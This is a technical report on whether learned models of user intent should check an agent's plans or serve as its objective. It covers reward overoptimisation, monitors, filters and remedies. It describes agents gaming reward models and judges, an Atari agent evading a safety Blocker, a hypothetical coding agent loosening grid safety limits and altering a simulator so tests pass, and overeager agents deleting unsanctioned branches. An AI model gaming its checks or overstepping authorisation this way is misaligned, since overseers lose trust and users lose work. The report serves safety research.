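# Using learned models of user intent to check an agent's plans instead of generating them

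## What a model of user intent is and where it can sit in an agent

An AI agent is a language model that runs commands, edits files and sends requests on a user's behalf. Users leave most of what they want unsaid, so some developers add a second component called an intent model, a learned model that estimates what the user wants or has authorised. An agent can use the same intent model in either of two ways. It can try to maximise the model's score, or it can form its plans by other means and submit them to the model for checking.

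A user tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project's version history. Some branches exist only on the user's machine, while remote branches are on a shared server, where colleagues may still need them. The agent lists the remote branches, writes a pattern that matches the ones that look stale, and prepares a command to delete every match. This case comes from the incident log behind Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the permission system in the company's coding agent.

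This agent was competent, and nobody attacked it. The benchmark paper *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats such cases as failures of authorisation rather than capability, because an agent can complete the stated task and still do damage through overeager actions, which are steps that make sense for the goal but that the user never sanctioned.

Nobody can directly observe what a user has "authorised", so the term needs a definition. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) gives working definitions of three kinds of intent. Expressed intent is the request as typed, here four words. Inferred intent is a model's interpretation of the request, perhaps "delete every branch that nobody has touched for six months". Authorised intent is the part of that interpretation that the system's fixed policies permit. An intent model produces inferred intent, which can be wrong.

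### How an intent model is made

The older method starts from comparisons. People look at two responses to the same request and pick the better one, and a neural network learns to give the preferred response the higher number. The result is a reward model. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which turns a pair of scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

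P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose plan A deletes only local branches whose work is already in the main version, and scores 2.0. Plan B deletes the remote branches and scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives an 82% chance that a person prefers A. The penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice, which is about 0.20 if they picked A and about 1.70 if they picked B. Training adjusts the network's scores to make the total penalty small over many comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scores to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points predicts who will win.

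A Bradley-Terry reward model uses the difference between two responses' scores to predict which one people will prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. This makes the model awkward to use as a check. A score of 2.0 means "probably better than a response to the same request that scores 0.5", not "acceptable", so someone has to choose a cut-off and test where the bad actions fall. Maximising the score also doesn't quite match what the model was fitted to do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers fit the reward function to comparisons and then use it to train an agent, and that the difference between those tasks can lead to suboptimal behaviour.

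The newer method needs no comparisons. A developer gives a general-purpose language model the user's messages, the proposed action and some instructions, and asks it to judge the action. Lambert describes this family of methods, called "LLM-as-a-judge", as a response to the cost of preference data, and adds that such judges tend to score lower than purpose-built reward models on reward-model benchmarks.

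*ToolFence* (2026) contains a good example of such a prompt. Its judge receives one proposed tool call at a time, along with the user's request and a label on each parameter showing whether its value came from the user, the output of a named tool, or the agent itself. Under the prompt's rules, values from the user count as strong support, while values from a tool count only if the user explicitly asked the agent to obtain them. In the branch case, the names came from a listing the user never asked for, so they would do little to justify the deletion.

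### Two positions for the same model

The component that proposes plans or actions is the planner. Its habits before the intent model has any influence on it are the base policy, which is a probability distribution over actions. To picture it, imagine giving the planner the same request a hundred times, and suppose that it proposes a careful local clean-up ninety times and the remote deletion ten times. (These numbers are invented.)

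In the objective role, the planner maximises the intent model's score. It can do this through search, by generating many candidate plans and keeping a high-scoring one, or through training, which adjusts the planner's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. In the filter role, the intent model only accepts or rejects the planner's proposals. A filter treats all acceptable plans equally, however much their scores differ. A filter's pass rate is the share of the base policy's proposals that it accepts.

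The simplest form of search is best-of-n, which draws n candidates from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This changes the planner's effective behaviour without changing its weights. The usual measure of the change is the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old one. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows quickly when the new behaviour often includes something the base policy almost never did. If selection moved the planner above from 90/10 to 50/50, the divergence would be 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

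Optimisation pressure is how far selection by the intent model moves behaviour away from the base policy, and KL divergence is an imperfect measure of it. For best-of-n, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a simple formula for the divergence, ln n − (n − 1)/n, which holds if no candidates tie. This gives 0.64 nats for four candidates, 1.84 for sixteen and 5.9 for a thousand, so each extra nat takes far more samples than the last. KL divergence works best for comparing runs of one method, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs much more of it than best-of-n for a similar effect.

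Optimisation pressure matters because of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Among the plans that a planner ordinarily produces, a high score may well go with a plan that the user would like. But picking the highest scorer out of a thousand favours plans that the intent model overrates as well as good plans. With enough pressure, the score can keep rising while the true value falls, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimisation.

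A monitor is one form of filter because it judges what the planner does without doing any planning, although it may be unable to stop the planner.

| | What it reads | What it returns | When it acts | Can it stop the action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | The user's request and one proposed action | Allow or block | Before the action runs | Yes |
| Critic | The user's request and a proposed action or whole plan | A verdict with reasons | Before the action runs, while the planner can still revise | Yes, by sending the plan back |
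| Monitor | The record of a run, so far or complete | An alert or a suspicion score | During the run or after it | Not necessarily |

The *ToolFence* judge is a classifier. A critic would respond to the branch deletion with feedback such as "the request does not mention the server; restrict this to local branches or ask", and the planner would try again. The grader in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), an auditing tool, works as a monitor would. It reads a coding agent's whole transcript and scores how far the actions exceeded the user's "effective mandate", the scope that a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorised. It could describe the branch deletion accurately, but only after the branches had been deleted.

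### Three kinds of error

An intent model can omit something the user cares about. The branch user cares about a colleague's unfinished work on the server and would say so if asked, but the request doesn't mention it. *Overeager Coding Agents* starts from the observation that users rarely list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer it from context. An intent model that reads the same request has to infer it too.

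A learned model of user intent can also reward something the user does not want. Lambert's examples are reward models that give high scores to long, confident-sounding but unhelpful answers or, through an accident of training, to rare tokens (fragments of text). For a coding agent, the model might overvalue thoroughness. If the people who made the training comparisons tended to prefer the bigger clean-up, the model may have learned that more deletion is better.

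The model can also be confident when the request was ambiguous. "Old" could mean untouched for months or already merged, and "branches" could mean local ones or all of them. The right response is to ask, but a filter that can only allow or block cannot do that. The prompt in *DelegationBench* (2026) lets its judge choose between acting, asking for permission, requesting missing information and refusing. Comparison data can also hide ambiguity. Christiano and colleagues let their raters mark two clips as incomparable, then left those pairs out of the reward model's training data.

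*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews a benchmark of 500 harmless tasks in which removing the explicit statement of scope from the prompt raised Claude Code's rate of overeager behaviour from 0.0% to 17.1%. The review suggests that the agent had been matching the scope sentence rather than working out the task's boundaries for itself. This result is about planners, but intent models may have the same weakness, since a prompted judge is often a similar language model reading a similar request.

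### Where the idea came from

Reward modelling took its modern form in June 2017. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and fitted a reward model to their choices. They trained the agent to maximise the predicted reward while collecting more comparisons. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a good hand-written reward. A year later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) turned the method into a research programme for making agents act in accordance with their users' intentions, and throughout this line of work the learned model is the agent's objective.

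A different approach comes from Paul Christiano's December 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents. He imagined an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Given the branch task, Arthur would look for the command that the user, on reflection, would rate highest, whereas a goal-directed agent would look for whatever leads to the tidiest repository. Christiano argued that Arthur's design fails more gracefully because, if Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly but doesn't pursue a flawed goal with all his ability. The drawback is that Arthur does nothing cleverer than Hugh can recognise as good. At chess, for example, he plays the moves that Hugh thinks are strong.

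Arthur is still maximising, however, so if he searches through enough actions, some will get a high rating by mistake. In the extreme case, the description of an action might itself manipulate Hugh into approving it. Christiano saw the problem and suggested that Arthur's internal decisions, including what to search for, should also follow Hugh's approval, so that Arthur would not go looking for Hugh's errors. Sceptics replied that this moves the errors into those internal decisions. In this report's terms, approval-direction falls under the objective role, though its objective is unusual. Later filters took from it the practice of judging the action itself instead of its distant results.

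An early learned filter appeared in July 2017, a month after the reward-modelling paper. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an attempt to have an agent learn Atari games without ever causing a "catastrophe", such as moving the paddle to the bottom of the screen in Pong. For the first four and a half hours, a human watched every frame, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one, and gave the agent a penalty. The researchers then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate those interventions, and it permanently replaced the human.

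A filter's false-negative rate is the share of bad actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of good actions it blocks. The researchers set the Blocker's threshold to keep false negatives as close to zero as they could, accepting more false positives. The Blocker let through no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Pong, this was true even when the agent had earlier been trained with rewards for seeking out the forbidden zone.

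Saunders and colleagues also ran an agent that received the penalties but had no blocking after the human left. It never entirely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the reason was forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its network's probability of choosing a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. This is some of the earliest evidence that the model's position in the agent matters, since a block still works when the agent has forgotten what the penalties taught it. However, the catastrophes were toy ones, and the blocked agent also received the penalties, so the experiment compares penalties alone with penalties plus blocking.

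The results were worse in Road Runner, where an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level than by playing the second. An early Blocker stopped the usual version of this strategy, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote, in a position the Blocker did not classify as dangerous. Its death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Twenty minutes of correcting labels, followed by retraining, cut the rate from 0.002 deaths per frame to 0.0001.

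The other obstacle was the human labour of labelling. The Pong Blocker needed about 120 labelled catastrophes. These occurred once per 166 observations, and each observation took 0.8 seconds of human attention, so collecting them took roughly four hours. With an agent that already avoided most catastrophes and produced only about one per 100,000 observations, collecting 120 would take 110 days. This kind of filter is therefore harder to train when the planner is better at avoiding catastrophes. Prompted language models avoid this problem because the prompt can be written without waiting for the planner to fail.

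Suppose the branch agent's intent model wrongly rates remote deletion as acceptable and scores it above the local clean-up, while the base policy still proposes remote deletion one time in ten. If the model only filters a single proposal, remote deletion gets through one time in ten, no more often than with no intent model. If the model chooses the best of sixteen candidates, it picks remote deletion whenever that option is among them, which happens 81% of the time. These figures assume the planner's behavior stays fixed, but the Road Runner agent changed its behavior until it found what the Blocker would let through. The figures therefore don't settle whether the model's position changes the harm its errors do when the planner can adapt.

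## Intent as the objective: how maximising a learned reward goes wrong

The harm a planner does by maximising an intent model's score depends on how quickly true value falls behind the score as optimisation pressure rises. Measuring this with real users would require human ratings at many levels of pressure, and neighbouring levels differ only slightly. Researchers have therefore mostly used a second, larger model in place of the user.

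### The gold-and-proxy experiment

The standard design comes from Gao and colleagues. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the truth. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of responses and always preferred the one it scored higher. The researchers used 90% of those labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Each smaller model is a "proxy" for the gold model, just as an ordinary reward model is a proxy for the people who made its training comparisons. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters then acted as the planner and maximised the proxy's score, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning. Since the gold model can easily score any response, the researchers could plot true value against optimisation pressure in fine steps.

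The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and R is the gain in gold score, two curves fit the results well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how fast true value rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. Both constants depend on the proxy and the method, and β shrank smoothly as the proxies got larger. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement-learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n would peak at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 candidates. Adding more candidates beyond that would make the chosen response worse on average.

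Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several shapes, so the formulas describe the data without a theory behind them. But they chose the best-of-n curve using data up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

The pressure formula for best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, can be derived by ranking all the responses the base policy might give by their proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, while the best of n draws lands at rank u with density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) under the new density. This equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u, which is −1/n. The result doesn't depend on the reward model's quality, so for a given n the planner moves equally far from the base policy whether the proxy is excellent or useless.

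Developers often try to limit overoptimisation by subtracting from the reward a KL penalty that grows as the planner moves away from its base policy. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty raised the planner's proxy score at a given divergence but not its gold score. The penalised planner followed the same gold curve and stopped earlier on it, which early stopping would also have achieved. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

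A larger planner didn't overoptimise more. With a 6-billion-parameter planner instead of a 1.2-billion one, the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. The larger planner gained less from optimisation because its responses were better to begin with.

### The same curve without a reward model, and with a prompted judge

Some training methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation, the best known, uses human comparisons to adjust the language model directly, making preferred responses more probable relative to the base policy and rejected ones less so. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested this method and two related ones on summarising Reddit posts. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with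 seven strengths of KL constraint, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

Performance again rose and then fell. Under loose constraints, most runs did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model began to overoptimise almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the three methods. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as their formula, so these data can't distinguish between the two original curves. Performance still rose and then fell after correcting for the length of the summaries, though the curve changed.

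Many intent models are now prompted language models, which have the same problem when a planner trains against them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. A judge model checked each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Three stronger models checked the same answers but had no influence on training.

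Three outside judges checked the criteria that the planner was newly credited with meeting since the previous checkpoint. When the planner was trained with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share of these credits that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the planner trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The planner trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

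The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds. In a third of the cases, a criterion required two things and the judge accepted only one. An intent model could fail the same way when it must confirm both that the user asked for a deletion and that the user meant these particular branches.

A better judge also couldn't make up for an incomplete rubric. Even when the planner was trained with the strong judge, strong models preferred it to the base model only when they graded with the rubric. When asked for an overall verdict, they preferred the base model. The trained planner's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and more long-winded. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) contains a similar case on medical questions unlike those in training. True quality peaked at 31.2% around step 240, while the training judge's score kept rising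 to 72%.

### How much pressure the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, provide one. If M is the number of comparisons behind the intent model and K is the KL divergence the planner may spend, the largest achievable gain in true value grows roughly as

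√min(ln M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities is the bottleneck. More optimisation pressure does not help once the data run out, and a planner that stays close to its base policy gains nothing from extra data.

The proof uses a simplified setting with a very large set of possible responses. Each response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of the set relevant, and the planner picks one relevant response after seeing the comparison results.

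K limits the gain. The base policy does not depend on the rewards, so its expected gain is zero and it rarely picks a response far above average. A policy only K nats away cannot pick such responses much more often. A standard inequality from information theory bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive number t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

M limits how well the planner can do because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The planner has no information about the others, so it can't do better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of m draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 ln m) above the mean, which gives a ceiling of σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

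To show that a planner can get near these limits, the proof uses all the comparisons on about √(2M) responses, comparing each pair once to get a full ranking. The planner then takes a random subset of about e^K relevant responses and chooses the highest-ranked one. For large budgets, its gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. The bounds have the same form when the labels contain random errors, but the constant in the lower bound is worse.

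In the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, drawn from up to 1,000 real chatbot prompts. For each of 128 new prompts, the researchers generated 8,192 responses, enough to apply 8 nats of optimisation pressure with best-of-n sampling. They recorded each proxy's highest average gold gain at any n.

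For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, a straight line in √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, and a line in ln M explained 99.0%. These fits are too close to show whether the square root is needed at this size. Lines in √M and M explained only 80.3% and 57.1%. With error-free labels, √ln M fitted the two larger proxies better than ln M did. When a third of the labels differed from the gold model's true preference, ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The evidence for very slow growth is therefore strong, but the exact form rests more on the theory.

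Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget in step with ln(pM). A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget can grow by about 2.3 nats, which in best-of-n means ten times as many candidates. If every response were relevant to every prompt (p = 1), going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the ceiling by only about a quarter.

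This rule isn't enough to choose a safe setting for a real agent. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the rule gives a rate of growth but not a number of nats. The researchers also found each peak by consulting the gold model, which a developer with real users doesn't have. They got similar fits with a second method, which reweights the 8,192 responses to imitate KL-penalised reinforcement learning. They did not train a planner, and they list training and human preferences as future work.

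### What a stand-in user leaves out

In a gold-and-proxy experiment, the gold model's scores are correct by definition, so the curves measure how badly the proxy copies the gold model. They don't measure how well the gold model would represent a person, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. Human labellers sometimes choose an option that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

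The request to "clean up old branches" shows how large the omission can be. Given only those four words, a gold model has no more information about a colleague's unfinished work on the server than the proxy does. If both score deleting remote branches highly, the experiment records perfect agreement, but the user loses the branches. A real user is exposed to the error the two models share as well as to the proxy's errors in copying the gold model. Gao and colleagues also note that reward models may be very similar to one another, in which case a proxy might copy a gold model more easily than it could learn from people.

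Human judgements also mix up goals with ways of reaching them. Someone who rewards an agent for deleting many branches may only want a repository that is easy to navigate. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which an agent does very poorly when it optimises a reward function that mixes the two even slightly. An experiment that uses a gold model can't reveal this problem, because it contains no separate record of what anyone wanted.

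### Why maximising finds the errors

Suppose an intent model's score is the true value plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. Among responses that score s above average, the expected true value is above average by only

s × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of any high score is luck. The planner's choices will have lower true value than their scores, but a higher score still means a better response on average, so this kind of error can't make true value fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

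Errors in a learned reward matter most near the top of the ranking. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from the known solution to KL-penalised reinforcement learning, which multiplies each response's probability by e^(score/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, the multiplier for a response that scores 1.0 is 148 times the multiplier for one that scores 0.5, so mistakes about mediocre responses hardly matter. Zhang and colleagues calculated that when a proxy misranks only the best responses, results can look fine at low optimisation pressure and then collapse as the pressure rises. A proxy that ranks just the best 10% correctly comes close to the optimum at moderate pressure. But the base policy seldom produces its best responses, so a dataset sampled from it contains few of them.

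The size of rare errors matters too. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) find in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a KL penalty can protect against a flawed reward depends on whether the reward's error is heavy-tailed. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x.

A planner that behaves normally 99.9% of the time and otherwise produces a response overrated by at least 1,000 points raises its average score by about 1 point or more. If the errors have a heavy tail, such responses might have a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy, in which case the change adds only about 0.006 nats of KL divergence from that policy. With an exponential tail, their original probability would be e^(−1000) and the divergence would be 0.99 nats. As the overrated responses get more extreme, the divergence in the heavy-tailed case shrinks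 towards zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies can then reach any score with almost no divergence, and so almost no penalty, while their true value is no better than the base policy's.

They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, loosening the penalty makes true value grow without bound. They tested two open reward models on random text, and one of them on chatbot text too. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. An algorithm that searched for extreme scores found nothing that would help a planner exploit the reward model. Using its best result 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

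That is good evidence against the catastrophic case for those two models, but ordinary overoptimisation can happen without heavy-tailed errors. The rubric reward in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment always lies between 0 and 1, so its errors can't be heavy-tailed, but their planner still exploited it. The theorem's independence condition also seems to fail in practice, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge.

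### Very capable planners and very large outcome spaces

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a planner far more capable than any in these experiments. The designer fixes the planner's reward, r̂, in advance. This reward depends only on outcomes and is a proxy for the designer's true preferences, r*. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold, V†, that even a planner that knew nothing about the world or the reward could reach.

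Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Random changes to the code would probably achieve nothing. A highly capable agent could find that most outages are protective shutdowns, loosen the safety limits that trigger them, and then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid these two tricks after thinking of them, but could not forbid every trick of that kind.

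The theorem gives a minimum for the information that r̂ must contain about r* if the planner is to stay above the threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × KL(V† ‖ v)

On the right, p is the chance that a capable planner could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the worlds it might face, for whichever outcome has the highest average. The small number v is roughly the value of maximising an arbitrary reward. The KL term compares two coin flips with success probabilities V† and v. It grows as safe outcomes become rarer, because the reward has to single out a safe one. Dividing by p reflects the need for backup plans, since any particular safe outcome may turn out to be impossible.

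If V† = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. That is about eight times what 300,000 comparisons can supply at one bit each, but it is less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues get far larger amounts because they suppose that specifying a single outcome could take terabytes and that the planner would need millions or billions of backups. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are. An intent model built from a language model also already has a great deal of information about human preferences from its training text, which counts towards the minimum.

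The basic theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version allows clusters of similar outcomes with equal value, but the paper argues that this helps little if similar outcomes are about equally attainable. Neither version covers rewards based directly on actions, and the theory doesn't settle what happens when developers follow the usual practice of training an agent for a limited time and then freezing it.

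Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited pressure can help. Under a mild condition, however few bits the designer provides, there is some proxy reward and some level of pressure with which the planner does better than an ignorant one. The proof doesn't show how to find that level.

### Remedies

Some remedies make the intent model less confident about unfamiliar plans. For example, developers can train several reward models on the same task, called an ensemble, and use the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose four models give the remote deletion 2.0 and a fifth gives it −1.0. The average is 1.4 and the minimum is −1.0, so a planner that maximises the minimum would probably choose something else. This fails if all five models learned the same mistake, which is likely when they share training data. Aouad and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report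 that ensembles can reduce overoptimisation. They cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, who write in the title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Pessimism means scoring a plan at the low end of the rewards consistent with the data. Aouad and colleagues cite a result by Zhu and colleagues (2023) that a planner trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds. That success is guaranteed only if the comparisons used to learn the reward cover the kind of behaviour a good planner would choose. Without that coverage, pessimism makes the planner favour familiar plans even when an unfamiliar one is better.

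The proof by Aouad and colleagues also indicates how an ideal intent model would score responses. Their proxy gives each response its expected true reward given the comparisons, so a response with no data gets the average score. For any planner that uses only those comparisons, the expected proxy score equals the expected true reward, and optimising harder never hurts on average. In their model, overoptimisation therefore comes from scores that are higher than the data support. Real reward models extrapolate from features such as length, and no known training method reliably makes them fall back to the average where data is missing.

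Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies similar caution to the stated goal by treating the reward a designer wrote as evidence about what they want. That reward is a good guide only in the situations the designer had in mind. The planner therefore considers many true rewards that could have led the designer to write this one, and avoids plans that score terribly under some of them. For example, a user who typed "clean up old branches" was probably thinking of clutter on their own machine. Deleting branches from the server would be a disaster under some plausible readings of the request, so the planner would leave those branches alone. The method needs a realistic account of how people choose their words or rewards, and it can't protect a concern that is missing from every candidate reward.

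Planners can also ask the user for more feedback. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the reward as the agent works and letting the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of, but they leave open when this would avert catastrophe. Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh human comparisons during training. With k rounds of feedback spread evenly over a total distance d, the predicted true score is βd ln k higher than with a single round. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes α and β stay the same in every round, which the researchers did not test.

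Refining how the reward ranks the best answers also helps. Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of excellent answers and add whatever distinguished them to the rubric. On health questions, planners trained with the original rubrics beat a reference model 21.7% of the time, while those trained with rubrics refined on four varied pairs of excellent answers beat it 34.4% of the time. The refined rubrics also delayed overoptimisation in longer runs.

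Developers still use simpler patches. The training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) maximises the score from a single open reward model, minus a penalty that grows with the length of the response. The penalty counters the well-known bias of reward models towards long responses, but it doesn't correct errors that developers haven't identified.

### Does a more accurate intent model make a better objective?

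Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most with one correct response and three wrong ones. Across 113 reward models, scores on this benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-n performance when each model chose the best of 16 responses to questions on mathematics, coding, facts and other subjects.

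The results were different with reinforcement learning, where the researchers trained a planner with each of 17 reward models. Poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well. Some of the highest-scoring models did badly because they were built from a different starting checkpoint than the planner, even when both checkpoints descended from the same base model. Others did badly because their training prompts differed from those used in the reinforcement learning.

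Optimisation pressure probably explains part of the difference. Choosing among 16 candidates applies little pressure, and the reward model scores only responses that the base policy already gives. Reinforcement learning can lead the planner to responses that no benchmark contains. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a mathematical reason as well. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the planner currently produces, the gradient is almost zero and training is slow, even if the ranking is perfect. Best-of-n needs only the ranking. The spread of scores also depends on the planner, so the best reward model for one planner may be a poor choice for another.

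Other comparisons also found that a reward model's accuracy is a weak guide to how well it works in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench was associated with worse results after reinforcement learning. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), how easily a reward model could be exploited mattered more than its RewardBench score. A planner trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its score largely by writing longer answers, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model.

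*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example. It compares two language models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that explain their reasoning before choosing between responses. The two scored within one percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. When each was used to train the same planner, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but the planner's measured ability kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

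Lai and colleagues had a stronger model check the explanations that two judges gave for their correct choices. On one benchmark, it found that 59% of RRM-32B's explanations were unsound, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply but cites its bullet points as the reason. That choice counts as correct on a fixed test, but a planner trained against the judge could learn to write bullet points. The comparison covers only two judges, and a written explanation may not reflect what determined the choice, but it does show that a benchmark can miss errors that training then exploits.

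## Intent as a filter: what blocking and resampling can guarantee

An intent model that overrates some harmful plans can do only limited damage when used as a filter. The limit depends on the filter's pass rate and holds even if the filter is very inaccurate.

### The 1/p bound

Suppose the base policy proposes action x with probability D(x), and the filter accepts some set of actions. The pass rate, p, is the total probability of that set. After each block, the planner draws again from the base policy until a proposal passes. Rejected actions then never run. The accepted ones keep their relative frequencies, but their probabilities now have to add up to 1 instead of p, so each becomes

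Q(x) = D(x)/p

The ratio Q(x)/D(x) is 1/p for every accepted action, so its average logarithm, which is the KL divergence from the base policy, is exactly ln(1/p). A filter that accepts half of all proposals applies 0.69 nats of optimisation pressure, and one that accepts a tenth applies 2.3 nats.

Now give each action a cost c(x) that is never negative, such as the hours of a colleague's work that it destroys. The base policy's expected cost is the sum of D(x)c(x) over all actions. With the filter and resampling, it is the sum of D(x)c(x)/p over the accepted actions only. Leaving out the rejected actions can't make the sum larger, so

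expected cost with resampling ≤ (1/p) × expected cost of the base policy

The planner could instead stop when the filter blocks an action. If stopping does no harm, the expected harm is the sum of D(x)c(x) over the accepted actions, with no division by p. This can't exceed the base policy's expected harm, even if the filter accepts actions at random or is more likely to accept harmful ones.

A developer can also allow a few retries before the planner stops. With at most k proposals, expected harm can grow by a factor of at most (1 − (1 − p)^k)/p, which never exceeds k. Three attempts can therefore at most triple the planner's expected harm, whatever the intent model accepts.

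All of these are worst cases. If a share b of the base policy's proposals is harmful, the harmful share after resampling is b × (false-negative rate)/p, where p is the filter's overall pass rate. Resampling therefore makes harm more common only if the filter passes harmful actions at a higher rate than actions overall. For example, if the planner that proposes remote deletion one time in ten has a filter with a false-negative rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the pass rate is 83%. Remote deletion then falls from 10% of actions to 2.4% with resampling, or 2% if the planner stops on a block.

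### Quantilizers

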